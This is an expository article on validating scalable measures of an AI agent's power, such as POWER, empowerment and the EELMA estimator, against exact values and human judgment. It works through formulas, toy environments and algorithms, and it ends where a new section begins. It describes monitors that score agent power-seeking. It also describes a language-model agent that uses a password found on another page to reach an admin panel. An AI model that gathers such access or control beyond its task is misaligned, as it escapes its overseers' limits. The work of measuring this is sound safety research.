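# How to validate scalable measures of an agent's power against exact values and human judgment

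## What a power proxy is and what it means to validate one

A power proxy is a computable score that stands in for an exact measure of an agent's power over its environment. In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a program in a maze, a robot, or a language model operating a web browser. Exact definitions of this power have existed since at least 2005, but people can compute exact values only in very small environments, so they use estimates in larger ones. Validating a proxy means gathering evidence that it still measures power in environments where the exact value can't be computed.

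Suppose a language model agent is looking up sales figures on a shop's administration site, which requires a login. The agent finds a username and password on another page, enters them and reaches the control panel. A monitoring program scores each action for power, and the score jumps at the password. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) saw such a jump in a similar experiment, reported in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. Whoever reads the log has to decide whether to believe the score. The jump could be an artefact of the software that computes the score, or a correct reading of a quantity that has little to do with what people mean by power. Or the agent may really have gained control over the site, which still leaves open whether it was seeking control or just doing its job.

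### The vocabulary of decision processes

Most of the exact definitions use the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent acting step by step. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. In each state the agent picks an action, and transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. A policy assigns a probability to every action in every state. A language model's policy depends on both the model and the prompt, so changing the prompt changes the policy.

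Take as an example a toy website with four states: a login page, an orders page, a settings page and a closed session. The agent can always wait, which leaves it in the same state. From any page it can close the session, and no action leads out of a closed session. Once logged in, it can switch between the orders and settings pages or log out. On the login page it can type a password. The correct password opens the orders page with probability 0.9; with probability 0.1 the server times out and the agent stays on the login page.

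A reward function represents one goal by attaching a number to each state on this map, say 1 to the orders page and 0 to the rest. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, so an agent with a discount factor close to 1 is patient. At 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its full value and a reward two steps away for 0.81.

### Two ideas of power

One tradition defines power as the ability to attain many different goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) give the example of money, which increases power because it helps with most things a person might want, and physical restraint, which reduces it. Their measure, POWER, is a normalised average, over many possible reward functions, of the best value the agent could attain from a state. On the toy website, a random goal assigns each of the four states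 a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In the closed session, the agent can only get that state's reward, which averages 1/2. From the orders page, it can settle in whichever of the four states has the highest reward, which averages 4/5.

The other tradition defines power as the ability to steer what happens next. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, start from the observation that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open. Empowerment measures this kind of preparedness as the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about its future states. In a deterministic world, it equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Empowerment one step ahead is two bits on the orders page, where the agent can reach four outcomes, and zero in the closed session, where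 it can reach only one. An agent can have zero empowerment even when the world around it is changing. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) checks its calculation on such a case, where the agent has only one available action, and reports empowerment of exactly zero over one, two and three steps.

Both measures concern what the agent could do, whereas effective empowerment, which Song and colleagues estimate, is the information that actions carry about future states under the policy the agent actually follows. An agent that always waits on the orders page has two bits of empowerment and no effective empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) explains effective empowerment with two agents in separate locked rooms, where the one with a key has more of it "even if it does not choose" to leave. The intuition is sound, but it fits empowerment better. If the policy never uses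 the key, the agent's actions carry no information about anything beyond the door, so the key adds nothing to effective empowerment as Song and colleagues define it.

### Why exact calculation gives out

Exact power is easy to compute with four states, but the number of states grows quickly in larger environments. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods, has 81 configurations with four disks, and each further disk triples the count, so twenty disks give about 3.5 billion. A five-by-five grid holding an agent and four numbered boxes has roughly 6.4 million arrangements. POWER is harder still to compute because it averages over reward functions, each of which poses a separate optimisation problem. Turner and colleagues note that finding an optimal policy is hard even for one reward function, and that there are uncountably many reward functions.

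The number of action sequences grows even faster. In the maze that Salge and colleagues describe, the agent has five actions (four moves and standing still), so there are 5 to the power n sequences of n steps. That gives 3,125 sequences for five steps, almost ten million for ten, and about 95 trillion for twenty. If each action has a certain outcome, one can ignore the sequences and count the cells the agent can reach. But if outcomes are partly random, each sequence can lead to several possible outcomes, and exact calculation soon becomes infeasible.

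The third difficulty, and the worst for web agents, is that the agent observes text, and many texts can describe the same state. For example, "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same position. Direct estimation, which computes effective empowerment from counts of observed transitions, needs to see a state several times with different actions. If every wording counts as a new state, most of these states appear only once, with one action and no others to compare it with. When Song and colleagues had a language model reword the observations in their grid, the average estimate from counting fell from 0.134 bits to 0.011, though the agent's control over the grid had not changed. A web page in their experiments could run to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), so exact repeats are unlikely.

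A proxy replaces the complete table of transitions with something smaller. An older method, which Salge and colleagues call impoverished empowerment, keeps only the action sequences that contribute most and builds longer ones from their end points. Song and colleagues' estimator, EELMA, learns from recorded runs instead. It converts each text into a short list of numbers, so that different wordings of the same state should get similar numbers. A neural network then learns to pick out the future that followed a moment from a batch of futures taken from other runs, once with the agent's action visible and once with it hidden. The more the action helps, the more information it carried about the future, and the estimate is the average difference between the two cases.

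This makes the measure scalable but introduces new sources of error. There may be too few runs, training may stop too early, and the conversion into numbers may merge different states. Some errors are obvious from the output. For example, EELMA sometimes returns negative values, although true mutual information is never negative.

### Having, gaining and seeking power

A score attached to a state describes the power an agent has there, but POWER assumes that the agent follows the best possible policy. Turner and colleagues note that this gives an odd result in a lottery, where some policy picks the winning ticket but nobody would say that the buyer has the power to win. They therefore also define a variant that uses the policies a limited agent would actually come up with. Salge and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from the empowerment it would compute using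 its own, possibly mistaken, model of the world. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, measure empowerment between actions and the observations an agent anticipates, so a wrong model could give a high score to an agent with little real control.

Measures of power can disagree about when an agent gains it. In the toy website example, plain POWER is already just under 4/5 for a patient agent on the login page, because some policy types the right characters, whether or not the agent has ever seen them. The variant for limited agents gives 2/3 to an agent that can only wait or close the session and nearly 4/5 once it has read the password, so the gain comes from reading the password and typing it adds almost nothing. Song and colleagues report their jump when the agent types the password. These results differ because the measures define power differently, not because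 any of them is miscalculated, and a human rater who hears the same story might agree with any of the three.

Whether an agent is seeking power depends on why it acts, or at least on what it would do in other circumstances. The literature uses the term inconsistently. Turner and colleagues say an action "seeks" more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER, so even a random click can qualify. This definition describes gaining power rather than seeking it. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, instead counts an action as power-seeking if it primarily aims at control, influence or surplus resources beyond what short-term survival requires. Under this definition, an agent that attacks another while already secure is seeking power, while one that attacks to get the minimum it needs to survive is preserving itself,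 even if it gains the same resources.

Whether an action counts as power-seeking also depends on the agent's instructions. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of power-seeking in frontier models, treats installing monitoring tools on request as fundamentally different from installing them unprompted. The language models that judged its logs saw the full context and still flagged too much as power-seeking, so the researchers corrected for this with human annotations. The login case looks less alarming once the instructions are considered, because Song and colleagues' prompt gave the agent the address of the page with the passwords, and the tasks required a login. Their paper still presents the case under the heading of power-seeking, but an appendix rightly concedes that high empowerment does not necessarily mean an agent seeks power, and the score should be read with that in mind.

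Capable agents do not always go where power is greatest, so one cannot infer that an agent seeks power from its capability. Turner and colleagues construct an environment where an agent chooses between a state with POWER 3/4 and one with POWER 2/3. For two-thirds of randomly drawn goals, the optimal move is towards the lower-POWER state. To show that an agent seeks power, one would have to vary its task and instructions and see whether it still tries to gain control when neither calls for it.

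### From the estimate to the concept

Motive aside, inferring an agent's power from a proxy takes two steps. The first goes from the estimate to the target quantity, the exactly defined measure that the proxy is supposed to track. For EELMA, the target is effective empowerment. This step fails when the proxy departs from its target, which is an estimation failure. The second step goes from the target quantity to the ordinary concept of power. It fails when the exact quantity departs from what informed, consistent raters mean by power, which is a definition failure that even a perfect estimator would not fix.

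| Comparison | Link under test | What a mismatch leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy with exact values, small environment | Estimate to target quantity | Very little, if the exact values are right |
| Exact values with human ratings, small environment | Target quantity to concept | Whether the definition or the raters are at fault |
| Proxy with another estimator, large environment | Estimate to target quantity, indirectly | Which of the two estimators is wrong |
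| Proxy with human ratings, large environment | Both at once | Which link broke, or whether the raters erred |

The last comparison concerns the environments people care about, but it is the hardest to interpret on its own. Small environments allow each link to be tested separately, but good agreement on a 25-square grid may not carry over to a website, where the texts are longer and the agent behaves differently. Anyone who relies on a proxy at scale therefore assumes that this agreement carries over. Comparing estimators only partly checks that assumption, because two estimators that learn from the same runs can share a mistake.

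Three terms from measurement theory recur in checks of this sort. Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when repeated with only irrelevant changes, such as a different random seed for a training run or a different rater. Convergent validity is evidence that a measure agrees with different methods of measuring the same thing. Discriminant validity is evidence that it does not merely track something else, such as novelty, harm or task success. Much of Song and colleagues' evidence consists of correlations between estimated empowerment and task reward, which bear on their hypothesis that empowerment tracks general capability. Those correlations are hard to interpret as evidence about power, because a score that measured only task success would produce them too.

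## Choosing the exact quantity the proxy should track

Before comparing a proxy with exact values, researchers must decide which exact quantity to compute. Two candidate quantities can rank the same pair of states in opposite orders, in which case a proxy that tracks one perfectly will disagree with the other. EELMA is meant to estimate effective empowerment, so comparing its scores with POWER would not test how well it does that.

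### POWER and the two kinds of empowerment

Write V*(s, R) for the total discounted reward that the best policy collects from state s under reward function R, and γ for the discount factor. Turner and colleagues define

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, R) − R(s)]

The analyst chooses the distribution of reward functions to average over. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, since the agent can't control where it starts. The factor in front converts a discounted total into a reward per step, which stays finite as the agent becomes more patient. POWER is the reward per step that an ideal agent could expect from the next step onwards, averaged over the goals it might have.

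Suppose the agent can reach any of k absorbing outcomes (states it can never leave) with certainty, and their rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. It picks the best one, so its POWER is the expected maximum of k draws. The maximum falls below x with probability x^k, so its expected value is the integral of 1 − x^k from 0 to 1, which is k/(k + 1).

An agent that can change nothing has a POWER of 1/2, so a score well above zero doesn't necessarily mean the agent has any control. POWER also barely varies where moves are reversible. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of rewards. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the POWER of neighbouring cells in a maze differs by at most 0.01, so any ranking of neighbours rests on tiny differences.

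The formula for empowerment over one step is

Empowerment(s) = maximum over p(a) of Σ p(a) p(s′|a) log₂ [p(s′|a) / p(s′)]

The sum runs over all actions a and next states s′. Here p(s′|a) is the chance that action a leads to s′, and p(s′) is the overall chance of s′ when the agent draws its actions from p(a). The logarithm is large when knowing the action makes the outcome much easier to predict. The sum is the mutual information between action and outcome, and the maximum is taken over all choices of p(a). For n steps, a becomes a sequence of n actions and s′ becomes the state at the end. If the agent can reliably choose among k outcomes, the result is log₂ k bits.

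Effective empowerment keeps the sum and drops the maximum. The agent's own policy π takes the place of p(a):

Effective empowerment(s) = Σ π(a|s) p(s′|a) log₂ [p(s′|a) / p(s′)]

The mutual information between an agent's action and the next state, under the agent's own policy, can't exceed its one-step empowerment. It can be low because the agent has little control or because the agent is predictable, and you can't tell which from the value alone. The exact values must cover the same number of steps as the estimates, since information about the next state and information about the state ten steps later are different quantities.

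### Counting the goals a person can reach

Mutual information has no direct reading in terms of goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, wanted a measure that does, because they propose building AI systems that preserve and increase human power. They treat a goal as a set of states that a person might want to bring about, and define the person's power as

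W(s) = log₂ Σ over goals g of V(s, g)^ζ

V(s, g) is the probability that g comes about when the person pursues it, given a model of how that person and everyone else behave. The model allows for habit, limited reasoning and mistaken expectations about others. A person who can achieve any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, the same as under empowerment.

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, usually 2, so that outcomes the agent can't reliably bring about count for less. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives a sum of 2, or one bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, gives 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or zero bits. Empowerment is one bit in both cases, because the two tosses share no outcomes and the outcome therefore shows which action was taken. POWER with uniform rewards is 0.667 in the first case and 0.617 in the second.

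A year later, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived a close relative of this measure from axioms. They replace V with a discounted probability of attainment:

Attain(s, g) = 1 if s is in g; 0 if s is a final state outside g; otherwise γ × the expected value of Attain at the next state

Attainment must satisfy six axioms. It may depend only on the probabilities of different courses of events. It is zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal, and it is 1 only once the goal holds. Before that, it depends only on the distribution of attainment values at the next state, and it rises continuously with them. Finally, if two states lead to some third state with equal probability, the value at that third state can't affect which of the two ranks higher. Several formulas satisfy these axioms, and Heitzig and Potham describe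 multiplying by γ as a pragmatic choice of the simplest one.

Seven more axioms turn the attainment values into one number:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Neutrality | Only the attainment values count, whichever goals they belong to |
| Monotonicity | Power rises continuously with the attainment of each goal |
| Independence | A goal equally attainable in two states doesn't affect which state ranks higher |
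| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal the person can't reach changes nothing |
| Reliability | Moving attainment from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power |
| Delay | Discounting every goal alike leaves the ranking of states unchanged |
| Composition | Power adds up across two environments that don't interact |

The first four axioms require power to be a function of a sum with one term per goal. The reliability axiom makes each term curve upwards as attainment increases, the delay axiom gives each term the form Attain(s, g)^ζ with ζ above 1, and the composition axiom makes the outer function a logarithm. The result is log₂ Σ Attain(s, g)^ζ, up to a choice of unit. The axioms don't determine the value of ζ or which goals to include.

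### Control allowed, believed and exercised

All these formulas contain probabilities, and the analyst has to decide whose to use. Wilson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of empowerment. Objective empowerment uses the environment's true transition probabilities, so it measures the control the environment allows. Subjective empowerment uses the agent's beliefs about those probabilities, so it measures the control the agent believes it has. True empowerment would measure what the agent can actually do, given its mistakes and the way its preferences narrow its choices. They have no operational definition of true empowerment, so nobody can yet use it as a target quantity.

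One example is a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and a shock in the other, placed at random. The agent cannot leave an arm after entering it, and a cue elsewhere shows which arm holds the cheese. At the start, the agent has three actions but only one bit of empowerment, because going left and going right have the same predicted results. Inside an arm, it has zero bits. After visiting the cue, it has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, because all three actions have different predicted results.

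In this maze the agent's beliefs match the true odds, so objective and subjective empowerment are equal. But an observer who knew where the cheese was would compute 1.58 bits from the start. Visiting the cue changes only the agent's knowledge, as reading the password does on the toy website. An exact value computed from a simulator's full state can therefore be the wrong reference for an agent that sees only part of that state.

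Wilson and colleagues also distinguish potential empowerment, the control an agent could exercise, from actual empowerment, the control it does exercise. A footballer with the ball could send it almost anywhere, but one who wants to score and is facing an open goal has only one option. Similarly, an agent that always wants the cheese has zero actual empowerment throughout. Actual empowerment can therefore be much lower than potential empowerment, and it is the closest of their notions to effective empowerment.

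Turner and colleagues' variant of POWER for limited agents comes closer to measuring ability, because it uses the policies the agent would actually find. In their example, an agent faces five final states, two of which can each be reached only by one action among an astronomically large number. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent scores 1/2 when it acts at random, 3/4 once it can reach the three easy states, and 5/6 if it can find all five. To use this variant, we need to model what the agent would do under goals it doesn't have, which is hard when the agent is a language model.

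### Two states in opposite orders

Suppose that in state A the agent can reach outcome 1 or 2 with certainty. In state B it can aim for any of outcomes 1 to 4, but each action reaches its intended outcome with probability 0.75 and each of the other three with probability 1/12. All outcomes are absorbing, and rewards are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

The POWER of A is 2/3, or 0.667. In B, the agent aims for the best of four outcomes, which is worth 0.8 on average. It reaches that outcome with probability 3/4, which contributes 0.6. The other three rewards add up to 1.2 on average, and the agent gets each one with probability 1/12, which contributes 0.1. The POWER of B is therefore 0.70, so B ranks above A.

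Empowerment reverses this ranking, giving A one bit and B 0.79 bits. B's four equally likely outcomes would carry two bits if the actions were reliable, but the noise removes 0.75 × log₂(4/3) + 0.25 × log₂ 12, or 1.21 bits.

Both calculations are correct. A miss in B lowers POWER only slightly, because the agent still reaches an outcome of middling value, whereas empowerment falls with all the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 measure can rank either A or B higher, depending on ζ. If each outcome is a goal and the person always acts optimally, B scores log₂(4 × 0.75²) = 1.17 bits at ζ = 2, above A, and 0.75 bits at ζ = 3, below A. The order switches at about ζ = 2.4.

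An accurate estimator of empowerment would therefore rank A above B, and would seem wrong if POWER were the reference. One needs to know which pairs of states the two measures can rank differently before attributing a disagreement to estimator error.

### The dominance order

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI adviser that can only talk and asks how much power a person loses by relying on it. The paper's basic notion of power is a dominance order on states. From a given starting state, each policy produces a record of the share of discounted time the agent spends taking each action in each state. One state is at least as powerful as another if every record possible from the second is also possible from the first. Equivalently, the best attainable value from the first state is at least as high for every possible goal, so the order doesn't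 need a distribution over goals.

A measure is monotone if it never falls when the set of possible futures grows. Oberman states that all monotone measures agree on the pairs the order ranks and can differ only on the rest. Agreement here has to allow for ties, since one measure may give equal values to a pair that another measure ranks.

For comparisons between different states, the record should begin at the next step, as it does in POWER. Oberman's record includes the starting moment, so the order never ranks two different states, not even the orders page above the closed session. If a goal rewards only state X, an agent starting in X collects the reward at once, while an agent starting anywhere else has to get there first and loses at least one step of discounting. No other state can match X on that goal, and every state has such a goal. Oberman's theorems avoid this problem because they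 compare the same state at two levels of the adviser's influence.

With that correction, the order is easy to check. The record determines where the first step led, because any visits that earlier states and actions don't account for must come from that step. So, if policies may change over time, one state dominates another exactly when, for each action available in the second, some action or random mixture of actions in the first gives the same probabilities for the next state.

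B can't imitate A, because no action in B reaches outcome 1 for sure. A can't imitate B, because A never leads to outcome 3. The order therefore ranks neither above the other. A state C that offers all four outcomes for sure dominates both, since the agent can pick outcome 1 or 2, or copy B's unreliable actions by choosing among outcomes at random.

| Measure | A: two sure | B: four unreliable | C: four sure |
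|---|---|---|---|
| POWER, uniform rewards | 0.667 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 0.79 bits | 2 bits |
| Goal attainment, ζ = 2, optimal person | 1 bit | 1.17 bits | 2 bits |
| Goal attainment, ζ = 3, optimal person | 1 bit | 0.75 bits | 2 bits |
| Goal attainment, ζ = 2, person acting at random | −1 bit | −2 bits | −2 bits |
| Effective empowerment, one fixed action | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

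POWER is monotone for any reward distribution, because a larger set of futures can't lower the best value for any goal and so can't lower the average. Empowerment is monotone at every horizon, because an agent in the dominating state can copy any first action from the dominated state and then continue with the same sequence. Its actions can therefore convey at least as much about the future as they could from the dominated state.

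Heitzig and Potham's 2025 measure is monotone if the person always acts optimally, but it can fail to be monotone under their model of limited reasoning. Someone who picks at random reaches each of A's two outcomes half the time and each of C's four outcomes a quarter of the time, so the measure scores A higher than C. The 2026 version can fail even for an optimal person. It counts a goal as attained if the starting state already belongs to it, so two states with identical options can get different scores. Turner and colleagues' variant for limited agents can also fail to be monotone, because its value depends on which policies the agent finds.

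Oberman's claim doesn't apply to effective empowerment, because a state's effective empowerment depends on the agent's policy. An agent in A that tosses a coin scores one bit, while an agent in C that always picks outcome 3 scores zero. An EELMA score that reverses a dominance ranking may therefore be correct.

The order also depends on which outcomes the states share. If C offered four sure outcomes that didn't include A's two, it would no longer dominate A, but empowerment and POWER with uniform rewards would still put C first. Measures can therefore agree on a pair that the order leaves unranked.

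When another party can interfere, even the set of possible futures depends on what that party does. Oberman handles this by taking the worst case. If u is the person's goal and ε the fraction of behaviour that follows the adviser, then

Guaranteed value(s, ε) = maximum over the person's policies of the minimum over the adviser's messages of the value under u

Heitzig and Potham instead take an expectation over modelled behaviour, so a helpful AI system raises a person's score. A proxy for one of these quantities needn't track the other, even for the same person in the same state.

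### Turner's case against empowerment

Turner and colleagues construct environments where they think empowerment measures power incorrectly. In one, a state's empowerment depends on whether the horizon is an even or odd number of steps, so it never converges as the horizon grows. But POWER converges as the agent becomes more patient.

The other case compares two environments in which the agent passes through an intermediate state before reaching a final one. In one, the choice of intermediate state limits which final states the agent can reach, and in the other the agent can choose the two independently. Empowerment is the same in both environments at every horizon, because it depends only on the state at the end of each horizon and not on how choices combine along the way. POWER is higher where the choices are independent, since an agent that wants a particular intermediate state and a particular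 final state can have both.

These cases show that empowerment can miss real differences in control, but not that POWER is the better target everywhere. The lottery case counts against POWER in much the same way. Turner and colleagues concede that empowerment could be repaired, perhaps by measuring information about whole trajectories, and Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, says only that POWER "seems better". Researchers validating a proxy should test several horizons, both odd and even, before treating an empowerment value as a fact about a state.

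### The objection to reward distributions

Unlike empowerment, POWER depends on the distribution of rewards, a weakness that Turner and colleagues acknowledge. If every goal in the distribution rewards only a particular dead end, that dead end has the highest POWER.

Less contrived distributions can also change whether A or B ranks higher. Suppose each outcome in A and B is worth 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. At q = 0.5, B still leads, 0.79 to 0.75. At q = 0.8, A leads, 0.96 to 0.93. Most outcomes are then worth 1, so two are usually enough, and reliability matters more than variety.

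The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises a related objection that theorems about power-seeking assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. Turner and colleagues show that swapping rewards between states can turn a desirable reward function into many undesirable ones. Thorstad replies that we want to know how systems will behave given the choices designers actually make. He is disputing a prediction about behaviour, so his objection doesn't directly apply to POWER as a measure. But it applies in part, because an average over all goals gives weight to goals that nobody would ever give an agent. Oberman, citing Thorstad and Christian Tarsney, calls the distribution over goals the known weak point of these theorems and rejects POWER partly for that reason.

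Turner and colleagues' main reply is to take any distribution, form every version of it by reassigning the rewards among the states, and count how many versions favour each of two states. If the first state's futures contain a relabelled copy of the second's, at least as many versions favour the first as favour the second. This extends the comparison to cases the dominance order leaves open, such as four sure outcomes against two different ones. But the method counts every version equally, and Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that some versions may be likelier than others in practice. It also doesn't help with A and B, since neither state's futures contain a copy of the other's.

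Turner's thesis extends the theorems from optimal agents to a wide range of decision procedures whose goals a designer can redirect. This addresses the objection that real agents aren't optimal, but it leaves open which distribution an analyst should use to compute POWER.

The dominance order avoids the choice but leaves many pairs unranked. Heitzig and Potham assign no probabilities to goals, but their neutrality axiom counts every goal on the list equally, so choosing the list has much the same effect as choosing a distribution. The score can change if an analyst splits one outcome into two trivially different ones and counts each as a goal. Empowerment similarly depends on which outcomes count as different. When observations also include the agent's position, as in a standard software version of the T-maze, Wilson and colleagues found that empowerment was at its maximum from the first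 step, before the agent had learned anything.

Every measure that reduces power to a single number seems to need a choice like this. For POWER, an analyst can at least compute the exact values under several plausible distributions and list the pairs of states whose ranking depends on the distribution. How a proxy ranks those pairs can't count for or against it until the analyst has specified which distribution defines the target.

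## Computing exact values in small environments

Once an analyst has chosen a measure, a horizon and, for POWER, a reward distribution, a small environment's transition table contains most of the information needed for the calculation. More computing time can reduce the error in POWER and empowerment to any desired level. Effective empowerment is harder to measure precisely because it depends on how a particular agent behaves, which analysts usually learn from a limited number of recorded runs.

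### POWER: solve many random goals and average

In October 2022 Gladstone AI released POWERplay, an open-source Python toolchain that estimates POWER in small environments. *Instrumental convergence in single-agent systems* (2022), by Gladstone co-founder Harris, gives the simplest example, in which an agent on a 3-by-3 grid can move in four directions or stay put.

1. Draw a reward for each of the nine cells, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.
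2. Set V(s) to zero for every cell. Then replace each V(s) with R(s) + γ × the highest expected V that any action offers at the next step, and repeat until no value changes by more than a small threshold δ. This procedure is called value iteration.
3. For each cell, subtract R(s) from V(s) and multiply by (1 − γ)/γ. The result is one sample of that cell's POWER.
4. Repeat with M fresh reward functions and average the samples for each cell.
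5. Divide the standard deviation of the M samples by √M to get the standard error of the average.

Stopping value iteration early leaves an error of at most γδ/(1 − γ) in V. The factor in step 3 cancels γ/(1 − γ), so the error in POWER is at most δ. With δ = 0.0001, about 90 sweeps over the grid are enough at γ = 0.9, and about 920 at γ = 0.99.

The larger error comes from sampling. A very short-sighted agent in a corner can choose among three cells, counting its own, so its POWER is the expected maximum of three draws, or 3/4. Its POWER is 4/5 on an edge and 5/6 in the centre. Single samples in the corner have a standard deviation of 0.19, so 1,000 reward functions give a standard error of 0.006, which is small enough to tell a corner from an edge.

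Differences between cells are harder to estimate when the agent is patient. As γ approaches 1, every cell's POWER approaches 9/10, and at γ = 0.99 neighbouring cells differ by at most 0.01. If the analyst drew 1,000 separate reward functions for each cell, the difference between two cells would have a standard error of about 0.004, and many real differences would be too small to distinguish from noise. The analyst can avoid this by using the same reward functions for every cell and computing the standard error of the differences. This takes no extra computation, since value iteration solves all the cells at once. Turner and colleagues' bound on neighbouring states also holds for each reward function separately, so the standard error of the difference falls to 0.0003 or less.

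Sometimes a formula makes sampling unnecessary. If the agent can reach every state in one sure step and stay there, as on the toy website's orders page, POWER is the expected maximum of all the rewards, whatever the discount factor. Turner and colleagues also work out a state where the agent can either stay or hop to a neighbour that sends it straight back. Its POWER is

(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

which anyone can use to test their code. The value falls from 0.667 for a short-sighted agent to 0.588 at γ = 0.9, because a patient agent that prefers the neighbour can only be there every other step. Harris states in a footnote that POWER always increases with the planning horizon, and this example shows that it doesn't. With positive rewards the total value does rise, but POWER is a reward per step.

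### Empowerment: the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

Empowerment requires a search for the action probabilities that convey the most information. The standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which starts from a trial distribution p(a), usually uniform, and alternates two updates:

Score each action: d(a) = Σ p(s′|a) log₂ [p(s′|a) / p(s′)]

Reweight the actions: new p(a) = p(a) × 2^d(a), divided by the sum over all actions

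An action's score is high if its outcomes are unusual given how the agent currently acts, and the reweighting makes such actions more frequent. The average score under p(a) is the information the actions currently carry about the outcomes. Salge and colleagues measure information in bits, which use base-2 logarithms, but write the second update with powers of e, which match natural logarithms. Mixing the two bases changes the size of each step, and the usual proof of convergence no longer applies.

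In this example, an agent can try to go left or right, and it ends up on the wrong side 10% of the time. The two actions are symmetric, so starting from a uniform distribution over them gives the answer immediately. The table therefore starts with an 80% probability of choosing left.

| Updates | Probability of left | Information (bits) | Highest action score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.358 | 1.324 |
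| 1 | 0.634 | 0.498 | 0.816 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.526 | 0.628 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.531 | 0.531 |

At the limit, the outcome has one bit of uncertainty and the slips account for 0.469 bits of it, which leaves 0.531.

Salge and colleagues stop the algorithm when the information changes by less than a chosen threshold, and Song and colleagues use a threshold of a millionth of a bit. A small change doesn't guarantee a small error, since the algorithm may be converging slowly. The last column gives a safer rule. True empowerment always lies between the current information and the highest action score, so the analyst can stop once those two values are close enough. Every action should start with a probability above zero, because the algorithm updates probabilities by multiplying them, and a zero would stay zero.

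*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, 2011) gives several cases that make good tests of an implementation. Empowerment is zero if all actions have the same outcome, or if the outcomes vary but the action has no influence on them. It is the logarithm of the number of actions if each action leads to a separate set of outcomes, even when chance decides the outcome within the set. The most useful test catches code that skips the maximisation over action probabilities, an error the other tests would miss. It has 101 actions, of which 100 lead to one state and the last leads to another. Choosing uniformly at random gives only 0.08 bits, because the agent rarely takes the last action. Empowerment is one bit, reached when the agent takes that action with probability one half.

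The standard calculation of empowerment over several steps assumes that the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance. Salge and colleagues cite work by Philippe Capdepuy in which an agent that can react along the way has more empowerment, so the calculation may understate what such an agent can do in a noisy world.

If every action has a certain outcome, computing n-step empowerment only requires counting the states the agent can reach in exactly n steps. The program starts with a list containing only the current state and, n times, replaces it with all the distinct states reachable in one step from any state on the list. Empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the final list's length. On the 3-by-3 grid, the corner's list has three cells after one step, then six, eight and nine.

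### How the horizon changes the ranking

| Measure on the 3-by-3 grid | Corner | Edge | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER, γ close to 0 | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.833 |
| POWER, γ approaching 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Empowerment, 1 step | 1.58 bits | 2.00 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Empowerment, 2 steps | 2.58 bits | 2.81 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Empowerment, 3 steps | 3.00 bits | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Empowerment, 4 steps | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits | 3.17 bits |

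After four steps the agent can be in any cell, so empowerment is the same everywhere. A proxy can't have rank agreement with a constant reference, so the horizon has to be shorter than the time it takes to cross the environment.

In other environments, a longer horizon reverses the ranking. Suppose a one-cell doorway joins two 3-by-3 rooms. In one step, the agent can reach three cells from the doorway and five from the centre of a room. In two steps, it can reach nine and ten, respectively. In three steps, it can reach fifteen from the doorway but only eleven from the centre, because the doorway gives access to both rooms.

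Harris found the same pattern for POWER in a maze. For a short-sighted agent, junctions scored highest, corridors next and dead ends lowest (the formula for an agent that looks one step ahead gives 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3 respectively), and all junctions scored about the same. For a far-sighted agent, POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the middle of the maze. A 220-cell grid with an irregular layout gave a similar result. A proxy that rated junctions highly would match the short-sighted values well and the far-sighted values poorly, so any report of the comparison should state the discount factor.

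Longer horizons also take more computation. The time for one sweep of value iteration is proportional to the product of the numbers of states, actions and possible next states, and the number of sweeps grows roughly as 1/(1 − γ). The five-by-five grid with four boxes and 6.4 million arrangements has 20 actions, four for the agent and four for each box. With 1,000 reward functions and a billion updates per second, computing POWER takes about three hours at γ = 0.9 and more than thirty at γ = 0.99.

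Empowerment takes little computation in deterministic worlds, where the list method needs at most n passes over the states. In noisy worlds, the number of action sequences soon makes computing empowerment impractical. Jung computes three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi with 500 states and six actions, which requires considering 216 sequences per state. Ten steps would require about 60 million. In his version for continuous environments, the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of sequences, because the algorithm compares each sequence's sampled outcomes with those of every other sequence.

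### Effective empowerment: counting what the agent did

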